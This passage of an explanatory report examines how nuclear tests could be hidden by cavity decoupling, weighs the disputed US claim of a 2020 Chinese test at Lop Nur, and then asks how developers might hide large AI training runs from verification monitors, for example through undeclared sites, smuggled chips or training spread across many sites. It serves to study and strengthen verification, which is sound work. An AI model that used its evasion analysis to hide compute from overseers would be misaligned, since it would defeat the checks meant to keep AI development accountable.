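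Critics of a complete test ban have cited decoupling ever since. But the National Research Council notes that the American government never gave much priority to nuclear experiments on decoupling, except at very small yields. Most of the evidence therefore comes from chemical explosions, and the nuclear evidence comes mainly from two tests.

### Sterling and Azgir

The United States carried out the first, Sterling, in Mississippi in 1966, and the Soviet Union carried out the second in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. Both took place in salt cavities left by earlier, much larger nuclear explosions.

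| | Sterling, 1966 | Azgir, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yield | 380 tonnes | 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes |
| Decoupling | Almost full | Partial |
| Decoupling factor from computer models | About 125 | 50 to 65 |
| Measured decoupling factor | About 72 | 12 to 15 |
| Apparent yield | About 5 tonnes | About 640 tonnes |

The Azgir factor follows from the magnitudes of two explosions. The 1971 explosion that made the cavity had a yield of 64 kilotons and a magnitude of 6.06. The 1976 explosion inside it had a magnitude of 4.06, so its waves were 100 times smaller. Its yield was 6.4 to 8 times smaller, which at the same depth should have made the waves smaller by the same factor. The cavity accounts for the remaining factor of about 12 to 16, which agrees with the published range.

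Stations as far away as Canada recorded the Azgir test. According to the National Academy of Sciences, news reports at the time said that monitors had quickly identified it as a decoupled nuclear explosion.

Computer models overestimated the reduction in signal both times. Just before Sterling, one predicted a factor of about 125, but the measured factor was 72. Modellers later adjusted their calculations to match Sterling, but the adjusted models still gave 50 to 65 for Azgir. Those factors imply a magnitude of about 3.3 to 3.6, close to the IMS's detection limit in that region, but the measured magnitude was 4.06, well above the limit. Two of the modellers, Goldstein and Glen, wrote in the subtitle of a 1993 paper that simulation is easy but prediction is difficult.

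The Azgir cavity was big enough to fully decouple only about 3 kilotons, and the explosion was roughly three times that size. This mismatch probably explains much of the low decoupling factor, so Azgir doesn't prove that decoupling stops working at larger yields. The National Research Council says nobody fully understands why decoupling has been less effective at several kilotons. Sterling, at less than half a kiloton, remains the largest nuclear explosion known to have been almost fully decoupled.

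The results are also weak evidence about hard rock, which is much more common than thick salt. No state is known to have decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock. Chemical explosions of up to about 10 tonnes there have given decoupling factors of 20 to 40. But a chemical charge releases its energy from a larger volume than a nuclear device does, and researchers are unsure how to convert chemical results into nuclear ones.

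### Could a 70-kiloton test look like one kiloton?

The National Research Council calls "doubly false" the claim that a 70-kiloton test in a cavity would look like a one-kiloton test and that monitors would miss it. Some critics of the test ban make this claim by applying Sterling's factor of about 70 to a much larger bomb.

First, nobody could fully decouple 70 kilotons. At a given depth, the cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield, so a 70-kiloton test would need more than 180 times the volume needed for Sterling's 0.38 kilotons. Larger cavities are harder to dig and more likely to collapse, and experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical above 10 kilotons. Second, monitors would not miss a signal equivalent to one kiloton, which is five times the Council's worldwide detection limit of 200 tonnes and twice the CTBTO's 500-tonne figure.

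Others have claimed that a state could hide a test of 20 or even 50 kilotons. The National Academy of Sciences answered in 2002 that monitors would detect such tests even if the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 70. The signals would then match those of explosions of about 290 and 710 tonnes set off without a cavity, and the Academy put the detection limit for most of the northern continents at about 100 tonnes.

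Multiplying that 100-tonne limit by 70 gives 7 kilotons as the most a cavity could hide. The Academy considered hiding an explosion that large implausible because a tester would have to overcome so many other difficulties. It concluded that nobody could reliably hide more than 1 or 2 kilotons, a figure it reached by judgement because no formula combines the difficulties.

In 2012, the National Research Council estimated how large a test a government could hide if it accepted no more than a 10 percent chance of detection. A government that had to evade only the IMS could, in theory, test nearly 3 kilotons in a salt cavity. Including other openly available seismic stations, which monitor earthquakes, lowered the limit to below one kiloton in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America.

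### Why nearby stations help

Decoupling weakens low-frequency seismic waves more than high-frequency ones. An explosion in contact with rock damages a large volume around it and produces relatively weak high-frequency waves for its size. A decoupled explosion behaves like a smaller seismic source, so its high-frequency waves are weakened less.

The Council cites calculations that give a fully decoupled 10-kiloton explosion a decoupling factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 at 10 hertz. For one kiloton, the factor falls to about 30 at 15 hertz and 10 at 25 hertz. Models have predicted decoupling poorly in the past, but the general decline at higher frequencies follows from the smaller size of the source.

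Distant stations lose most of this advantage because high-frequency waves fade with distance. Where the rock transmits waves well, stations within about 1,600 kilometres can often record waves of up to 20 vibrations a second. The Council lists most of Russia, the areas around the Chinese and Indian test sites, and all of North Korea as having such rock.

Nearby stations may be able to detect a decoupled test without the high frequencies. A fully decoupled one-kiloton test would produce a seismic signal like that of an explosion of about 15 tonnes, which the Council says the IMS can detect at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site. In north-east China, seismologists have detected chemical explosions of one or two tonnes from about 300 kilometres away.

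### The traces a cavity does not weaken

A cavity muffles the seismic waves but does not reduce the amount of radioactive material. A decoupled 5-kiloton test might register on a seismometer as a 70-tonne explosion, but it would produce as much radioactive xenon as any other 5-kiloton test. The cavity can also make the gas harder to contain. An ordinary test melts the rock around the device, which helps seal in the gas, while a decoupled test leaves hot gas under pressure against walls that may already have cracks. Even ordinary containment often failed in the Soviet Union. The National Academy of Sciences reports that all the Soviet underground tests at Novaya Zemlya and about half of those at Semipalatinsk released some radioactivity, and decoupling was not the cause. After Mill Yard, a small American test in 1985 that may have been partly decoupled, radioactive material reached the atmosphere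 when workers cleared the tunnel.

Digging the cavity creates further evidence. The tester has to remove a great deal of rock or salt, and satellites may detect the waste, the equipment or a slight sinking of the ground. Reusing a cavity from an old nuclear test avoids the digging, but monitors know where those cavities are. The eight Soviet cavities large enough to fully decouple a one-kiloton explosion are all in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, so Russia lost control of them when the Soviet Union broke up. Creating a new cavity with a nuclear explosion would require one at least 14 times larger than the explosion to be hidden, and monitors would detect it.

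Choosing a site involves similar trade-offs. Salt has given the best decoupling, but most areas with thick salt have few earthquakes and no large mining explosions, so even a small seismic event there would attract attention. The Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites have no salt deposits thick enough, and North Korea has no known salt. There is hard rock at or near those sites, but it usually has cracks through which gas can escape.

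The tester also has to control the yield. An explosion larger than planned releases more energy, and if it damages the cavity walls, the cavity hides it much less effectively. A government trying a new design is especially likely to get the yield wrong. It also needs instruments to learn anything from the test, which means more equipment and more people who know about the test. If the design needs several tests, the risk of detection grows with each one.

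For these reasons, both reviews judge an evasion plan as a whole. The Academy conceded that some of the difficulties have known solutions and that specialists were confident of solving others, but a tester has to solve all of them at once. If a government faced ten independent difficulties and had a 90 percent chance of overcoming each, it would have only a 35 percent chance of overcoming them all. The real difficulties are not independent, because a government with tight control over a remote region would find several of them easier. Evasion is still harder than one would conclude from the seismic figures alone, but neither review put a probability on any of the difficulties, so we cannot say how much harder.

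An assessment of a concealment method should therefore cover every trace the method leaves, including the new ones it creates, as well as how far it weakens the main signal. This also applies to hiding a test among mining explosions, the only other underground method that both reviews took seriously. Mining companies normally fire sequences of small charges, so a single large explosion would stand out. The Council considered this method impractical for tests above about 10 to 50 tonnes. Combining it with a cavity could hide a larger test, but the tester would then face the difficulties of both methods.

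### The case that larger tests are feasible

Several specialists have been less confident that monitors would detect a decoupled test of more than a kiloton. The Council names Turnbull and Leith among those who proposed that large cavities could hide such tests. Leith pointed out that industry has created very large cavities in salt, and that China and Iran have widespread salt deposits. Stevens and colleagues calculated in 1991 that even an explosion much too large for its cavity could have a high decoupling factor.

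The Azgir measurements contradict Stevens's calculation, and Murphy, another specialist in modelling decoupling, acknowledged that the models did not fit such explosions. The Council also argued that many of the industrial cavities are too shallow to contain a nuclear test or are full of liquid, which would transmit the explosion's energy to the rock. No country is known to have tested in a salt cavity dug for the purpose, but a capable state with a suitable cavity might be able to.

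Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had carried out two evasive tests in mines. The Council replied that seismic stations had detected both. Forty-seven stations recorded the first, a 2.1-kiloton explosion on the Kola Peninsula in 1972, at magnitude 4.6, far too strong for a decoupled test. The reply is less convincing for the second, a 0.3-kiloton explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. A seismic array in Norway recorded it, but apparently nobody publicly identified the explosion from that recording at the time. Ringdal and Richards published their analysis in 1993, after *The New York Times* had reported the explosion. They gave it a magnitude of 3.3, and the Council attributed the weak signal to soft rock.

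The main disagreement is therefore about tests between 1 and 10 kilotons. The Council's seismologists considered decoupling factors of 50 to 100 at those yields "not credible" for the countries that most concerned the United States. No explosion has directly tested that judgement. The lack of data also makes the result hard for the tester to predict, so the Council's argument is most convincing for a government that needs to be confident of success, and less so for one that would gain a lot from a single test and could accept being caught.

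### The Nevada experiments

The National Research Council recommended in 2012 that the United States use modern experiments and computer models to study decoupling if it remained a concern. A series now under way in Nevada does this with chemical explosives. Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, describe a plan for three explosions in the same tunnel complex. Each uses the same amount of explosive, about 13.6 tonnes, equivalent to 16.3 tonnes of TNT. Only the space around it changes:

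| Explosion | Date | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 October 2023 | None: sand filled the space between the explosive and the rock |
| B | Planned for 2026 | Full, in a large chamber |
| DL | Planned for 2027 | Partial, in a smaller chamber |

This design allows a much cleaner comparison than Sterling and Azgir, which differed in yield, site and how well the explosion suited the cavity. The researchers can also make comparisons with the old American nuclear tests nearby.

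On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, set off another chemical explosion in the tunnel. The agency said the experiment focused on detecting decoupled tests, but did not give the explosion's size or say whether the decoupling was full or partial (NNSA, 2026). Based on the 2024 schedule, it was probably experiment B, the fully decoupled one. The agency said China had used decoupling in June 2020, an accusation China had rejected as "entirely unfounded", according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

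The announcement contained no results, and the published findings appear to come from the 2023 explosion. *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (Seismological Society of America, 2024) reported that stations at least 250 kilometres away recorded that explosion, and described a plan to release the seismic and sound data after two years. *Measurement of Close-in Ground Motion from an Underground Chemical Explosion* (Robey, Wright and Cochrane, 2025) covered the movement of the rock near the source. These findings do not provide a decoupling factor, which researchers can calculate only by comparing the 2023 records with those of a decoupled explosion.

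The researchers are also studying signals other than seismic waves. In 2023, they packed xenon and tritium with the explosive to see how gas moves through the rock (*Series of Chemical Explosive Experiments with Subsurface Noble Gas Transport*, 2025). Junor reported that part of the electromagnetic signal did not match a simple model (*Signatures of underground chemical explosions*, 2025). Arena wrote that scientists at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, were revising their ideas about how electromagnetic waves and carbon monoxide travel through the rock (*Explosive evidence*, 2025).

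The series should show which signals a chamber weakens and whether current models can predict this. It is unlikely to settle the argument over tests of 1 to 10 kilotons, because its explosions are chemical and yield less than one-sixtieth of a kiloton, and the rock is volcanic ash rather than salt or granite.

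## What could be settled about the alleged Chinese test of June 2020?

The United States says that China carried out a decoupled nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, and China denies it. The main public evidence is a seismic signal so weak that independent seismologists cannot tell whether it came from an explosion or a small earthquake.

### Accusation and denial

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. It was the first time the United States directly accused China of violating its obligations as a CTBT signatory, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). In 2019 the State Department had only expressed concerns about Chinese activities, and its April 2025 compliance report did not mention any such tests, according to the military news site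 TWZ.

DiNanno also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The passage, quoted in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), leaves it unclear whether he thought the 2020 test had been that large.

The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analyses had not changed that finding. On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume, and Liang notes that DiNanno mentioned this announcement just before turning to China.

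On 17 February DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw gave details at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A station about 720 kilometres away, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He also said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts, Daily Sabah reported.

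Makanchi belongs to the IMS. In a second statement that day, the CTBTO said that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from the network's data alone.

Yeaw sounded slightly less certain in Geneva on 23 February, calling the event a "probable explosion" and saying that more information would follow (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing* (2026)). China again rejected the accusation, calling it "speculation and vague insinuations" (Adnkronos' *Beijing rejects US accusations on nuclear test, ‘completely unfounded’* (2026)). Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China had not commented on the seismic events themselves.

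### Why did the CTBTO's account change?

The CTBTO's two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a network can record an event without finding that it matches a nuclear test. But the first was easy to read as evidence that nothing had happened, and NPR (2026) reported it alongside arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis's finding that public seismic data contained no sign of an explosion near the site. The second made clear that the network could not rule out a test.

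Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change unexplained and suggests that the CTBTO and the United States may have been in contact, since the second statement came on the day of Yeaw's talk. Routine procedure may explain part of the change. The seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, reports that the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin for the days around 22 June lists only one event in the region, with a magnitude of 3.87, about 80 minutes after the alleged test. The bulletin, which normally requires signals at three stations, therefore did not include the two tiny events. Analysts may have looked again once Yeaw had given the station and the magnitude. That would still not explain why the CTBTO's first statement, which referred to "more detailed analyses", did not mention the two events.

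### What one station can show

The Norwegian institute NORSAR found the signal independently. The signal's P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as in many explosions. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

If the event was an explosion in firm contact with the rock, NORSAR put its yield at 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. The magnitude formula for Lop Nur gives a similar 5 to 20 tonnes. A chemical explosion, which the CTBT permits, could easily be that large. The 2023 experiment in Nevada was equivalent to about 16 tonnes. Yeaw nevertheless said it was "pretty obvious" that a nuclear chain reaction had taken place, but conceded that the seismic data could not reveal the explosion's size (Jewish World Review).

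The location is also uncertain. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, but Rusten notes that the CTBTO's two approximate locations are more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. The two locations are about 60 kilometres apart. With a single station 720 kilometres away, an error of five degrees in the measured direction of the waves would move a location by about 60 kilometres. The coordinates therefore do not support the American account, but they do not rule out the test site either.

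No one has published a reliable depth for the 2020 events. Gibbons and colleagues were able to determine the depth of the February 2022 event near Lop Nur, but its waves were about 110 times as large as those from the 2020 events.

### The 12-second gap

Two jolts close together can come from an underground explosion and the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes, according to Stone (2026) in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, favours an explosion and treats the second signal as the collapse.

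The published details fit that explanation poorly. A cavity collapses where the explosion took place, but the CTBTO's two locations are far apart, although both locations could be wrong. The order of the signals is also a problem. The blog post *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, from Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes the seismologist Steven Gibbons, who had not yet reached a conclusion, on a recording that Yeaw presented in Geneva. Gibbons noticed a signal about 10 seconds before the one that the Americans had lined up with known earthquakes for comparison, and both came from a similar direction. If these are the CTBTO's two events, the Americans seem to have treated the later one as the explosion, in which case the earlier one cannot be the collapse that followed it.

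A collapse would also weaken SWP's yield estimate. SWP multiplies an apparent yield of 10 tonnes by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tonnes. But an explosion that damages its cavity is usually less well decoupled, so the true factor could be lower.

### Searching for other traces

Kitov searched the IMS records from 21 to 23 June for events that the routine bulletin had missed. Like Schaff and colleagues in their North Korean study, Kitov used recordings of known events as templates. The search found 30 events in an area slightly larger than France, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were at places with a history of small events, and 20 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested mining and other industry. Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test.

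This result is only weak evidence against a test. Kitov knew the alleged date but not the time, and no analyst had checked the computer's list. The templates came from events in the CTBTO's bulletin since 2003, so they did not include China's declared nuclear tests, which ended in 1996. The method could easily miss an explosion at a place with no suitable template. Liang cites a 2020 report in which two experts at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, said that templates from known tests might let the IMS detect new tests of a few tons or less.

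Kitov's list shows how common small events are in the region. Twenty events in those daytime hours over three days is about one every 80 minutes, so a random ten-minute period would have about a 12 percent chance of containing one. How the United States found its event therefore matters. If it already had intelligence pointing to a test at that time and place, a matching signal would strongly support the claim. If analysts had searched years of records for anything near Lop Nur that looked like an explosion, they would probably have found something. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had evidence beyond the public seismic readings.

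Satellite images have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They called the result inconclusive, because China could have tested elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. Later images show new tunnels and drilling rigs. One analyst told Stone that two recent shafts were "most likely" for nuclear explosions, but shafts dug since 2020 are weak evidence of what happened that June.

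Osugi notes that no one has announced finding radioactivity from the event either. A small, well-sealed test might release too little to detect. A decoupled test of several hundred tonnes would produce far more radioactive xenon than a 10-tonne one, so the lack of reported xenon is stronger evidence against the larger test, though still weak.

### One signal, several conclusions

| Who | Conclusion | Main reason |
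|---|---|---|
| US State Department | A decoupled nuclear test | The signal does not fit an earthquake or mining |
| Chinese government | No test took place | It says the accusation is speculation and a pretext |
| CTBTO | Cause unknown | Both events were far below 500 tonnes |
| NORSAR | Could be an explosion or an earthquake | The wave mix fits both, and only one good station recorded it |
| SWP | Inconclusive, but a test is a serious possibility | The double signal, and China's failure to offer a convincing explanation |

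The American allegation is hard to refute because it includes an explanation for the missing evidence. If China had tested in a large cavity, stations would have recorded a weak signal, as they would from a small earthquake or chemical explosion. The signal's size therefore can't show which of these occurred. The lack of visible changes at the site doesn't help much either, since a government hiding a test would try to avoid them.

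The mix of waves is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of explosions and 10 percent of small earthquakes would look like explosions in Makanchi's recordings. The observation would then multiply the odds of an explosion by nine. Someone who had thought an explosion 1 percent likely would now put it at about 8 percent, and someone who had started at 50 percent would reach 90 percent. American officials may have started with a higher probability because of secret intelligence, or because China has carried out only 45 declared tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and has more to learn from another. Neither reason lets an outsider check the conclusion.

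Decoupling also makes the yield almost impossible to determine. The same signal would fit an explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes without a cavity, or 60 to 600 tonnes in a cavity, given the decoupling factors of 20 to 40 from the hard-rock experiments. With Sterling's factor of about 70, the upper end would be about a kiloton. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it is a salt lake. But Liang says China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, and the National Research Council found no salt thick enough at the site.

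SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes points to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But SWP reached that yield by assuming that China had decoupled the explosion, which is part of what the United States needs to show. Without that assumption, the yield is small enough for a chemical explosion.

An allegation of decoupling can still be tested, since the digging and any leaking gas could leave traces. Chinese seismic stations closer to the site could also have recorded the event well enough to determine its location and depth. SWP treats China's failure to provide a convincing explanation as a reason to take the accusation seriously. An innocent government might be unable to explain a tiny earthquake, but it could release its records. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, cites the State Department, which reported in 2020 that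 China had blocked the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors. Such secrecy makes the accusation harder to dismiss, but China might also want to protect lawful military work.

### What the treaty would have allowed

If the CTBT had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation, either directly or through the CTBTO, and then requested an on-site inspection. Osugi lists these options along with voluntary notice of large chemical explosions, which might have prevented suspicion. But such notice applies only to explosions above 300 tonnes, so it would not have covered a chemical explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes.

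An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have found radioactive gas, or an innocent source such as a mine. Finding nothing would have been harder to interpret, because inspectors might have searched the wrong place. The United States made its public accusation more than five and a half years later, by which time any radioactive xenon that escaped had decayed.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Conference on Disarmament that the network was "never meant to stand alone", and that governments could take voluntary steps before the treaty enters into force (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). Rusten suggests neutron detectors at test sites, which could show whether an experiment had produced a chain reaction. Such measures would help with future experiments but could not settle what happened in 2020. According to SWP, China and Russia have declined an earlier American invitation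 to send observers to the Nevada site.

### The evidence by December 2026

The accusation grew in March, when, according to UNITED24 Media, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. The United States could therefore have unpublished reasons for confidence, but the report gives outsiders no second event to examine. The CTBTO had issued no further press release on the matter by early July (CTBTO's *Press Releases*). SWP still called the evidence inconclusive in August. The Nevada experiment of 30 September added no evidence about Lop Nur. Apparently, nothing published by December settled the question.

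The public evidence neither justifies Yeaw's near-certainty nor clears China. When an alleged test is this far below the network's threshold, an accuser could make the claim more credible by publishing records from several stations and explaining how it first learned of the event. Even the single recording that Yeaw presented was useful, because it let Gibbons notice a signal that the American label had left out. A lack of detections does little to protect the accused government when the alleged test is this small. If China did not test, its best defence would be to release its own seismic records or let outsiders visit the site.

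## Could a large training run escape the monitors?

Power meters and chip accounts work only at data centres that inspectors know about. Writers on AI verification worry that a developer could train a model at an undeclared site, or spread the training over many sites, each too small to need registering. Daley calls an undeclared site a detection problem, and describes a run spread over several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Monitors might see some of the small sites without realising that they are part of the same training run.

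Test-ban experts had a similar worry about decoupling. They concluded that a cavity hides less than one would expect from the seismic figures alone, because the tester has to meet many other conditions at the same time. A developer hiding a training run also needs chips, buildings, electricity, staff and money, and has to keep all of them secret.

### Searching for buildings

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its researchers learn of sites from sources such as news reports, company announcements and other databases, then look for permits and check satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. In late 2025, the database covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026, it covered 86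 sites and 44 percent (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46 percent for 3 December, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a site would be detected. The researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so many of the sites they miss are probably just smaller or older. They also rely heavily on announcements, press coverage and permits, which a secret site would try to avoid.

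*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. This figure rests on one analysis, in which software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the smaller ones. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. MIRI's draft requires clusters above 16 H100s to be registered, so satellites could help enforce that requirement only for very large clusters.

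A search would also turn up many buildings where no large training run is taking place. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw a lot of power around the clock. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 figure that more than 80 percent of data centre electricity goes to work other than AI.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the sea floor a less likely hiding place than an underground or disguised site on land, but do not dismiss the risk. Monitors would have the best chance of noticing an underwater site during construction and maintenance. Similarly, the digging for a decoupled nuclear test may be easier to detect than the explosion.

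### Why MIRI would track chips

In their report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart doubt that verification could rely mainly on searching for secret buildings. They think such a search might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips. For smaller sites they would rather track the chips, which are also closer to what the agreement regulates. A rule about buildings would send inspectors into many data centres that have no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

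The supply chain makes chips easier to track. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. There are millions of them and, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Each government would have to declare where its AI chips are. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check a random sample of the chips. Scher and Thiergart hope that strong political support would help to locate "a significant fraction" of existing chips. But by their reasoning, governments can be confident there is no secret project only if they have accounted for nearly all the chips.

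This first count matters so much because it limits what a hidden site could contain. If monitors track every new chip, only chips that the first count missed can be in secret use. The count would then put an upper limit on what the monitors could have missed, as threshold monitoring does for nuclear tests.

### How many chips are missing?

Public data gives a rough idea of how many AI chips are unaccounted for today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures, which put the world's stock at about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China, and smaller companies and unknown owners have about 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. Governments should be able to trace more, because they could demand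 sales records. But inspectors would still have to find the 15.7 million, since knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell them where it is.

Chips can go missing even when a government tries to control them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

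The researchers reached this estimate in two ways. They got a median of about 530,000 chips from indictments and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains, and about 700,000 from the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. Both figures depend heavily on guesswork. The publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 chips, and the researchers had to allow for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, also with a wide range.

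Some of the evidence comes from mismatched records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A Singapore-based cloud company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Inspectors making a first count could compare records in the same way, with much better access to them.

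The smuggled chips are missing from American records but may appear in Chinese ones. Selling them is legal in China, so if China joined a halt, its government could order the owners to declare them. If the government wanted to cheat, foreign inspectors would have few sales records to check its declaration against. Some of the smuggled chips are probably also among the million or so unaccounted for, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

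### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a model in one place, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so the groups can be farther apart. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own fast network. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training across several clusters from projects in which volunteers contribute the computing power. They expect both to make training harder to detect and shut down, but say that export controls remain relevant.

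MIRI's draft agreement covered distributed training from the start, because it counted any chips working together over a network as one cluster. But the drafters had thought ordinary internet connections were too slow for practical training. MIRI researcher Robi Rahman then reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to extrapolate from them. His results suggested that slow connections were a weaker barrier than the drafters had assumed.

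They also exposed a gap in the registration rule, which measured clusters only by computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an unregistered cluster could hold a larger model than MIRI had intended. MIRI added its memory limit in April 2026 to close this gap.

MIRI announced the change before publishing the study, so readers could not yet check the figures. According to the announcement, the memory limit "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a leading model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), the full study published in May, gives the same fivefold increase in sites, but the cost rises by only about half for the one model size it was calculated for. The announcement also said that the change closes the loophole, whereas Rahman writes that it makes evasion expensive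 and complicated but not impossible.

Even a doubling is small by Scher and Thiergart's standard. They wrote that verification against a rich government should aim to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a banned run take more than 100 times as long. They accept that weaker measures can be useful in combination, and Rahman defends the memory limit on those grounds. More sites mean more purchases and more technicians, so there are more chances that somebody reports the project.

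Rahman judged how well each recommended measure would work:

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

None of them rates high against a government. The first rating also assumes that chips can prove where they are, which today's chips can't do. Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, but one country's programme can't easily reach people who work on another government's secret project. Rahman concludes that existing technical measures are not enough by themselves. Monitors would also need informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work, such as looking for unexplained purchases.

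These conclusions are uncertain for larger runs. The largest published experiment that Rahman cites was below MIRI's run limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the results above that size are extrapolations.

### Is it like digging a cavity?

Spreading a training run across sites weakens the signal at each one, much as setting off a nuclear explosion in a cavity weakens its seismic waves. But distributed training is less efficient, so the run needs more chips in total. Counting chips is therefore like measuring radioactive xenon in test-ban monitoring, because a cavity does not reduce the amount of xenon an explosion produces. If monitors had accounted for nearly every chip, spreading out the run could not weaken that evidence.

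Physics limits decoupling, however, and experts generally consider it impractical above 10 kilotons. Distributed training has no known limit of this kind, and it improves with research. Rahman describes the gap in enforcement as "actively growing". A halt might slow that growth but would probably not stop it. Rahman assumes that even under MIRI's restrictions, training methods would become about 50 percent more efficient each year, compared with a threefold improvement today.

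The other traces of a hidden run may fade too, whereas a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion produces as much xenon as it did in 1976. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same run needs less electricity over time.

Failure is also less serious for the developer. If a nuclear test turns out larger than planned, it may damage the cavity and be detected immediately. If a training run fails for technical reasons, the developer still has the chips and can try again. But a training run has to stay secret for much longer than an explosion, and Rahman points out that the risk of discovery through informants, inspections and financial investigations builds up over that time.

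There is also less evidence about concealment for AI than for nuclear tests. Seismologists could check their models of decoupling against the Sterling and Azgir tests. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial in which monitors looked for a hidden training network.

### Does the many-conditions argument carry over?

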